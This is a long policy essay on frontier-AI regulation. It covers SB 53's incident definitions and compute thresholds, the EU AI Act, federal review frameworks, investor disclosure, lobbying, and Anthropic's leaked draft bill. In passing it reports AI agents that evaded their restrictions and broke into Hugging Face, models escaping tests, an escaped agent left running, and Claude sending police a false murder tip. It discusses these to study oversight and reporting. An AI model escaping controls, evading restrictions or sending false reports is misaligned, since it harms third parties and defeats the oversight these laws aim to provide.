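*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) argues that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, either because a developer lost control of a model or because someone stole or tampered with its weights. The third requires a catastrophe to have happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents evaded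 their restrictions, which does not necessarily involve deceiving anyone.

SB 53 also does not require companies to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident if nobody is hurt, even though the thieves could then use the model without any safeguards. The European Code treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives companies five days to report it. California's governor had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report a theft of weights or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

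### What counts towards 10²⁶ operations

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. If 25,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Legislators chose this figure to cover the most capable models without burdening smaller developers. Kaplan's December 2026 article showed that most of that year's Claude models used fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

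California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that its figure, which is below the law's compute threshold, also includes later training. Most Claude models released in 2026 are therefore probably not "frontier models" under California law.

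Anthropic is still likely to be a "frontier developer", because a company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the line. Anthropic's statement concerned only "most" models, and a commenter replying to backslashN thinks Mythos and Fable are probably above it. But most duties under SB 53 apply model by model. Anthropic must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. If an agent running on one of the smaller Claude models escaped and killed someone, Anthropic would apparently have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

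The way the law adds up computing power can also produce odd results. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's first training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. If the company later uses another 2 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version becomes a frontier model, even if it is only slightly better. If a small model learns from a larger one's answers, the law does not specify whether the larger model's training counts toward the small model's total.

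These problems are smaller in Europe. The Act presumes systemic risk starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so a model that used 5 × 10²⁵ would be well above the threshold. The Act's explanatory text also counts computing power that a developer uses to generate training data. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it poses no such risk.

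Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that training methods often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall tenfold in about four and a half years.

Computing power does have advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it does not depend on how hard someone tries to draw out a model's abilities. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. Under the criteria in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. The present definition is hard for outsiders to verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too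 high, so outsiders might well have thought that the law covered models it did not.

The department stopped taking public comments for its first review on 1 June, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. It can only recommend that the legislature change the law. A fairly simple fix would be to require any company that has trained a frontier model to report serious incidents involving any of its models. This would add almost no work for harmless products, because a company would only have to report incidents that caused serious harm.

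New York's amended RAISE Act defines a large developer by revenue instead of a measure of computing, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Revenue is easy to verify and, unlike computing, does not shrink as training becomes more efficient. But a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would avoid the extra duties on large developers, however capable its models were.

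### Federal access, by agreement and by order

Congress has passed no comparable law. Instead, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so a company that refuses does not violate it.

That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The government did not need an AI licensing system to take a product off the market. Other companies deciding whether to cooperate voluntarily presumably noticed, which may make them more open with officials but also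 gives them a reason to hide a weakness that could provoke a similar order.

Companies would find cooperation easier to judge if the rules were public. The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

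In September the government released 132 pages of records. The AI critic Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". At the end of October, officials withheld another 30 records. These include a seven-page document entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information reports that officials withheld the records despite an agreement the government had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

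The officials relied on three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. The third is hard to apply to a finished policy, because courts have generally held that an agency may not withhold the rules it actually follows by calling them deliberations. The classification argument could be much stronger for parts of the document. If the government published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign spies would learn which abilities worried American officials most.

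That argument does not easily apply to every page. A company could learn which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts and who makes the decision without learning anything useful for building a weapon. Officials told Protect Democracy that they could not separate any such passages from the secret ones. Until a judge or a new policy changes this, a small developer may not know whether the framework applies to it, and voters cannot tell whether a company that claims to follow it has promised anything demanding.

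### What investors learn and lawmakers do not

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose far more than the federal framework has made public. American securities law requires a prospectus to describe the material risks of the investment, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If the prospectus contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. Companies therefore warn of almost every possible risk, usually without estimating how likely each one is.

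The dangers described in Anthropic's prospectus, such as losing to rivals or owing far more for computing power than its cash would cover, are dangers to its shareholders. A lawmaker considering limits on self-improving AI needs to know how Anthropic's success might endanger everyone else.

Risks to investors and risks to the public can be very different in size. Investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might reasonably ignore $300 million of damage to strangers that nobody could trace to the company's model, so the company might not have to disclose it in a prospectus. The company would have to disclose the loss of a customer who pays $5 billion a year, although that loss would not concern a safety regulator. Near misses are especially easy to leave out because they cost shareholders nothing, but they are often the best warning of a later accident.

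Securities law discourages companies from telling investors that a problem might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over reports that treated a privacy failure as a possibility after the company had already found one in its Google+ social network. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would have risked a lawsuit if it had warned investors that its models might break into outside systems without adding that some already had. Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

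A company can reasonably emphasise different things to investors and to lawmakers, but what it tells them should be consistent. Anthropic's prospectus seemed to present recursive self-improvement as central to its business only weeks after Amodei had urged caution about it. A legislator who had read only his September essay would underestimate how much a limit on recursive self-improvement would cost the company, and so how hard the company might find it to support one.

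### Secrecy and the agencies that receive the reports

The public cannot read the incident reports that companies file with California, because they are exempt from public-records requests. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). There are good reasons for this confidentiality. A report that explained exactly how an agent escaped would help attackers until other companies had fixed the same flaw. Companies might also report fewer doubtful cases if every report immediately became news.

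The first of these reasons no longer applies once developers have fixed the flaw. Researchers who find a weakness in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. California could similarly publish incident reports after a fixed delay, and extend the delay if a fix took longer. SB 53 instead provides for a yearly public summary, starting in 2027, that must not identify the companies.

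Anonymous summaries work well in aviation. Pilots and other aviation staff send NASA tens of thousands of confidential safety reports a year, so a published account rarely identifies its author. But only a few companies will report to California. If the state received three reports in a year, it probably couldn't publish enough detail to be useful to other developers without revealing who had sent them.

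Officials also have to understand the reports they receive. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Its incident form has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use, according to CounselStack's copy of the law. That might be enough to show that something serious had happened, but not whether the same flaw existed at other companies. The office would have to ask for logs, but the reporting section gives it no express power to demand them.

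*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators choose stricter rules. It says California still has to decide how to sort incoming reports, among other questions, and calls for a stronger system of evaluation. Its contributors' later careers suggest that agencies may struggle to keep experts. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic and an adviser to the project has gone to OpenAI.

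The Governor of California's November 2026 announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, recommends that the state go much further by setting baseline standards, requiring independent testing throughout development and widening the range of incidents that companies must report. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. These recommendations are not law. The announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests. If companies had to report all of those, the office would need people who could quickly pick out the few that called for a shutdown.

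Until legislators act, a California official who learned that the agent from Lyon was still running could call the company or pass the report to someone with more authority, but could not use SB 53 to order the company to stop it. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand information, examine a model and require a company to withdraw it from the European market, but a withdrawal would not necessarily stop an agent running on the company's own computers in California.

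## How companies advise and lobby lawmakers about risk

Legislators who want to go beyond today's reporting laws need to know what AI can do, what it will soon be able to do and which safeguards work. Frontier AI companies know more about this than anyone, and have the most to gain or lose from the rules. Every industry advises lawmakers about its own regulation, but an AI company's claims can be harder to check than a carmaker's. Although a legislator can have someone buy a car and crash-test it, nobody outside an AI company can test an unreleased model without the company's permission.

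### What the public can see

| Channel | What the public can see | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| **Testimony** | Everything witnesses say at an open hearing | Talks with the committee's staff beforehand |
| **Written comments** | The full text, if the agency or company publishes it | Letters that nobody publishes |
| **Private briefings** | Usually nothing | What each side told the other |
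| **Lobbying** | Quarterly spending, lobbyists' names and the bills they discussed | Which side the company took, and its arguments |
| **Campaign money** | Donors to political committees | Donors to many non-profits that also spend on elections |

A witness who knowingly lies to a congressional committee can go to prison, but nobody is likely to check what a chief executive says at a private dinner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dined with President Trump before the White House meeting of September 2026. They reportedly discussed AI regulation, but *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that the details never became public. Anthropic is also starting a programme to advise candidates in the 2028 presidential election, according to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026). Candidates may find the briefings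 very useful, but voters will have no way of knowing whether Anthropic told both parties the same thing.

Lobbying is easier to measure because companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. The figures below cover different periods and should not be added together. They come from four sources based on those filings: digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting; Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026); POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*; and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

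| Who | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| **Google** | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| **Microsoft** | January to June | About $5 million |
| **Anthropic** | January to June | $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier spending |
| **OpenAI** | January to June | $2.22 million, nearly double |
| **Meta** | July to September | $5.9 million |
| **OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together** | July to September | About $7.5 million, up 61 per cent in a year |
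| **Eleven technology and AI companies, with their trade groups** | January to March | $20 million |

These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent roughly two cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue in the first half of the year.

Much more money goes into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, their leaders and investors by late September, before the midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors, and to non-profits, which need not name them. The best-known super PAC, Leading the Future, began with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes separate AI rules in each state, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's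 RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. The gift is publicly known because Anthropic announced it.

### What the companies have asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. By November 2026 he was again proposing that developers prove their safeguards work before passing each new capability threshold, this time by agreement among the companies.

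Between the two hearings, the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly caught up with the best American models, and a new president who opposed AI regulation took office. Only DeepSeek's progress is a good reason to give a senator different advice.

*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately argued to European officials in 2022 that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk and should escape the strictest rules in the draft AI Act. This position is compatible with supporting licensing for future models. But senators who heard only OpenAI's testimony would have thought the company more in favor of regulation than it appeared to European officials.

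California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tested whether companies would support a strict law that was close to passing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic's first letter, in July, offered support if legislators made large changes. After they made some of those changes, Amodei wrote to the governor in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Lansing writes that Anthropic opposed the bill, but this describes only the July letter.

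Anthropic endorsed the weaker SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to similar federal or European arrangements.

The main dispute then moved to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI had asked the White House for preemption in written comments in March 2025. That summer Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Anthropic opposed, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own federal bill that would override SB 53, the law it had endorsed 13 months earlier. The company had always said it would prefer a good federal law, which makes this less of a reversal but leaves open whether its bill was good enough.

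### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler made this idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A safety law that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $40 billion, but 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. A large company might therefore exaggerate the danger to get a law that its small competitors may be unable to afford.

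Other critics suspect that companies play down the danger to avoid rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". His claim leaves out Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, although most large donors do seem to want lighter rules.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether AI companies exaggerate or understate risk to lawmakers. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared climate forecasts by Exxon's scientists with later temperatures. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate, yet the company had spent years publicly casting doubt on climate science. If AI companies were exaggerating, their private estimates of danger would be lower than their public ones. Lawmakers can also check whether a company still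 supports strict rules when they are about to pass, and whether those rules would hurt small competitors more than the company.

The little evidence that has emerged from inside the companies mostly suggests that they play down the risks. Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research seemed higher than its public one. OpenAI's executives kept to their testing schedule after employees warned them about poor monitoring. No comparable evidence seems to have emerged of leaders who privately thought the danger was smaller than they claimed.

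Anthropic tells investors in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of extinction used to have no downside for Anthropic and helped its brand, but that a prospectus exposes the company to lawsuits. The point is fair, but prospectuses list remote risks as well as likely ones, so the warning doesn't show how likely anyone at the company thinks a catastrophe is.

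The capture theory, that large developers want strict rules to protect them from competition, doesn't fit companies' positions on actual bills very well. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal does fit, because licences can keep newcomers out. But most large developers fought SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on large companies, and so accepted compliance costs that small rivals would avoid.

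Anthropic has also faced the opposite accusation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the company's early promise to "sound the alarm" if the evidence became worrying with its leaders' strong public optimism about controlling AI. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down partly answers this criticism.

A company could overstate the future dangers of its technology while understating the faults in its current products. Talk of enormous future dangers makes the technology sound valuable, while admitting to a current fault invites lawsuits. Legislators would therefore learn more by asking a company which tests its products failed last month than how worried its chief executive is.

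### A standard for honest advice

A company that wants lawmakers to trust its advice should first give probabilities and say how uncertain they are. Suppose a rule would cost $5 billion a year and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the chance is one in 100 a year, the rule prevents $50 billion of expected damage a year and is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 10,000, the rule prevents only $500 million, which is less than it costs. Testimony that AI "could be catastrophic" doesn't help a committee decide whether to adopt the rule. Even a wide range of probabilities is more useful, because legislators can compare it with the ranges other companies give.

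Companies should also tell lawmakers about unreleased capabilities that bear on a law under discussion. For six weeks in the spring of 2026, while New York was amending the RAISE Act, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not yet announced. A legislator who relied on public models would have badly underestimated what AI could already do to a computer network. Details of a new hacking ability could help attackers or competitors, so a closed briefing is often better than an open hearing. A company that keeps the method secret should still disclose that the ability exists.

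Disclosing unfavourable findings matters because lawmakers can't ask about a test they have never heard of. If a company runs ten tests of its safeguards and describes only the eight that went well, its testimony may be entirely true and still mislead the committee. A company that reports its failures looks worse than one that hides them, so this part of the standard works best when the law requires it of every company.

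What a company tells lawmakers about risk in private should match what it says in public. It can give a senator confidential details, but its conclusions should be the same, because outsiders can correct a mistake only if they know about it. This would also make it harder for the company to emphasize the risks to a safety committee while playing them down to a finance minister.

A company should explain how its proposal would affect its own business and its competitors'. A good proposal may also be profitable, but a legislator who knows that a clause would save the company $1 billion will read that clause more carefully. Disclosing these effects would be easy, since listed companies already tell investors how new laws might affect them.

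Finally, companies should correct their errors and tell the people who relied on those errors, because legislators keep using old testimony for years. If Altman had written to the senators who heard his 2023 testimony to explain why he no longer supported licensing, they could have judged whether his reasons were about AI or about politics.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is a good test of this standard because the full text leaked. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and that no other agency could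 suspend a model. Independent evaluators would examine the companies and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators under Anthropic's bill could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. Companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

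A judge deciding whether to block a model would also have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

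Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape their controls, and automated AI research. There is also a reasonable case for involving a judge, since officials who can force a company to withdraw models by letter, as the Commerce Department did in June, could use that power to punish a company they disliked. But a court order takes time, and an escaped agent can do a lot of damage in a few days. The bill could have let officials stop a model immediately for, say, 14 days and required a judge's approval to extend the halt.

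By the standard above, Anthropic did best at reporting unfavourable findings. That same month, it disclosed that Claude had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. It also corrected itself quickly. Within days of the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

Anthropic did much less well on openness. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If so, Anthropic had little reason to keep the text confidential. The general principles may well have been public, but the objections were to particular clauses, and safety experts found the problems almost as soon as they could read the text. Companies often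 share drafts privately before they are ready to defend every word, but publishing this one would have given legislators better advice sooner.

The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecasts, and legislators needed to see the two together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. Yet the bill would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set safety standards for models, so Congress would have had to pass a new law each time the technology outgrew the old one.

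Anthropic had an obvious interest in the bill, which seems designed to prevent a repeat of the June order. It is not public whether the company's lobbyists mentioned this interest in their meetings. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government failing to enforce rules against everyone.

### What candour costs

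In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The filing does not name Trump. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, lists possible forms of this: investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Anthropic adds that the rules it supports could slow its growth, and that regulators have used its disclosures to demand more of it than of less transparent competitors. It still expects to continue its advocacy.

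Anthropic can point to real disputes with the government. The Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation. Litigation over the label continued elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the company, and officials could bring back export controls.

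Some of this had causes other than the companies' candour about danger. The Pentagon dispute was a disagreement about a contract, and it began when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Commission's investigation covered several AI companies, including some that had said much less about danger. Austin suspects that officials may use such investigations to push the whole industry to move faster.

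The false tip in Philadelphia is a better example of how disclosure can hurt a company. VandeHei and Allen report that after Anthropic disclosed it, the administration declared that notifying people of such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". The demand applied to every AI company, which is fair, but Anthropic got the bad headlines.

Critics reply that Anthropic benefits from its candour. Lansing thinks openness about risk is good publicity that makes the company look trustworthy, and that Anthropic wants regulation as long as it can control it. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares within a month of the filing, whatever the political danger.

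The critics are probably right that Anthropic can speak out without serious harm to itself, but its treatment may have more effect on companies that are still deciding whether to speak. *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* quotes Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that when one major company accepts regulation, "it makes everyone in the industry look selfish". Competitors therefore have a reason to want that company punished. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the unwritten terms of the White House accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An executive who has promised to project optimism will find it hard to tell a senator that a test went wrong.

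Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that a frontier company seen as neutral is one of very few sources that could credibly give early warning of a larger disaster. Political spending makes that neutrality harder to believe. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". Four months later, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. A politician whose opponent that group supports now has an easy reason to ignore the company's next warning.
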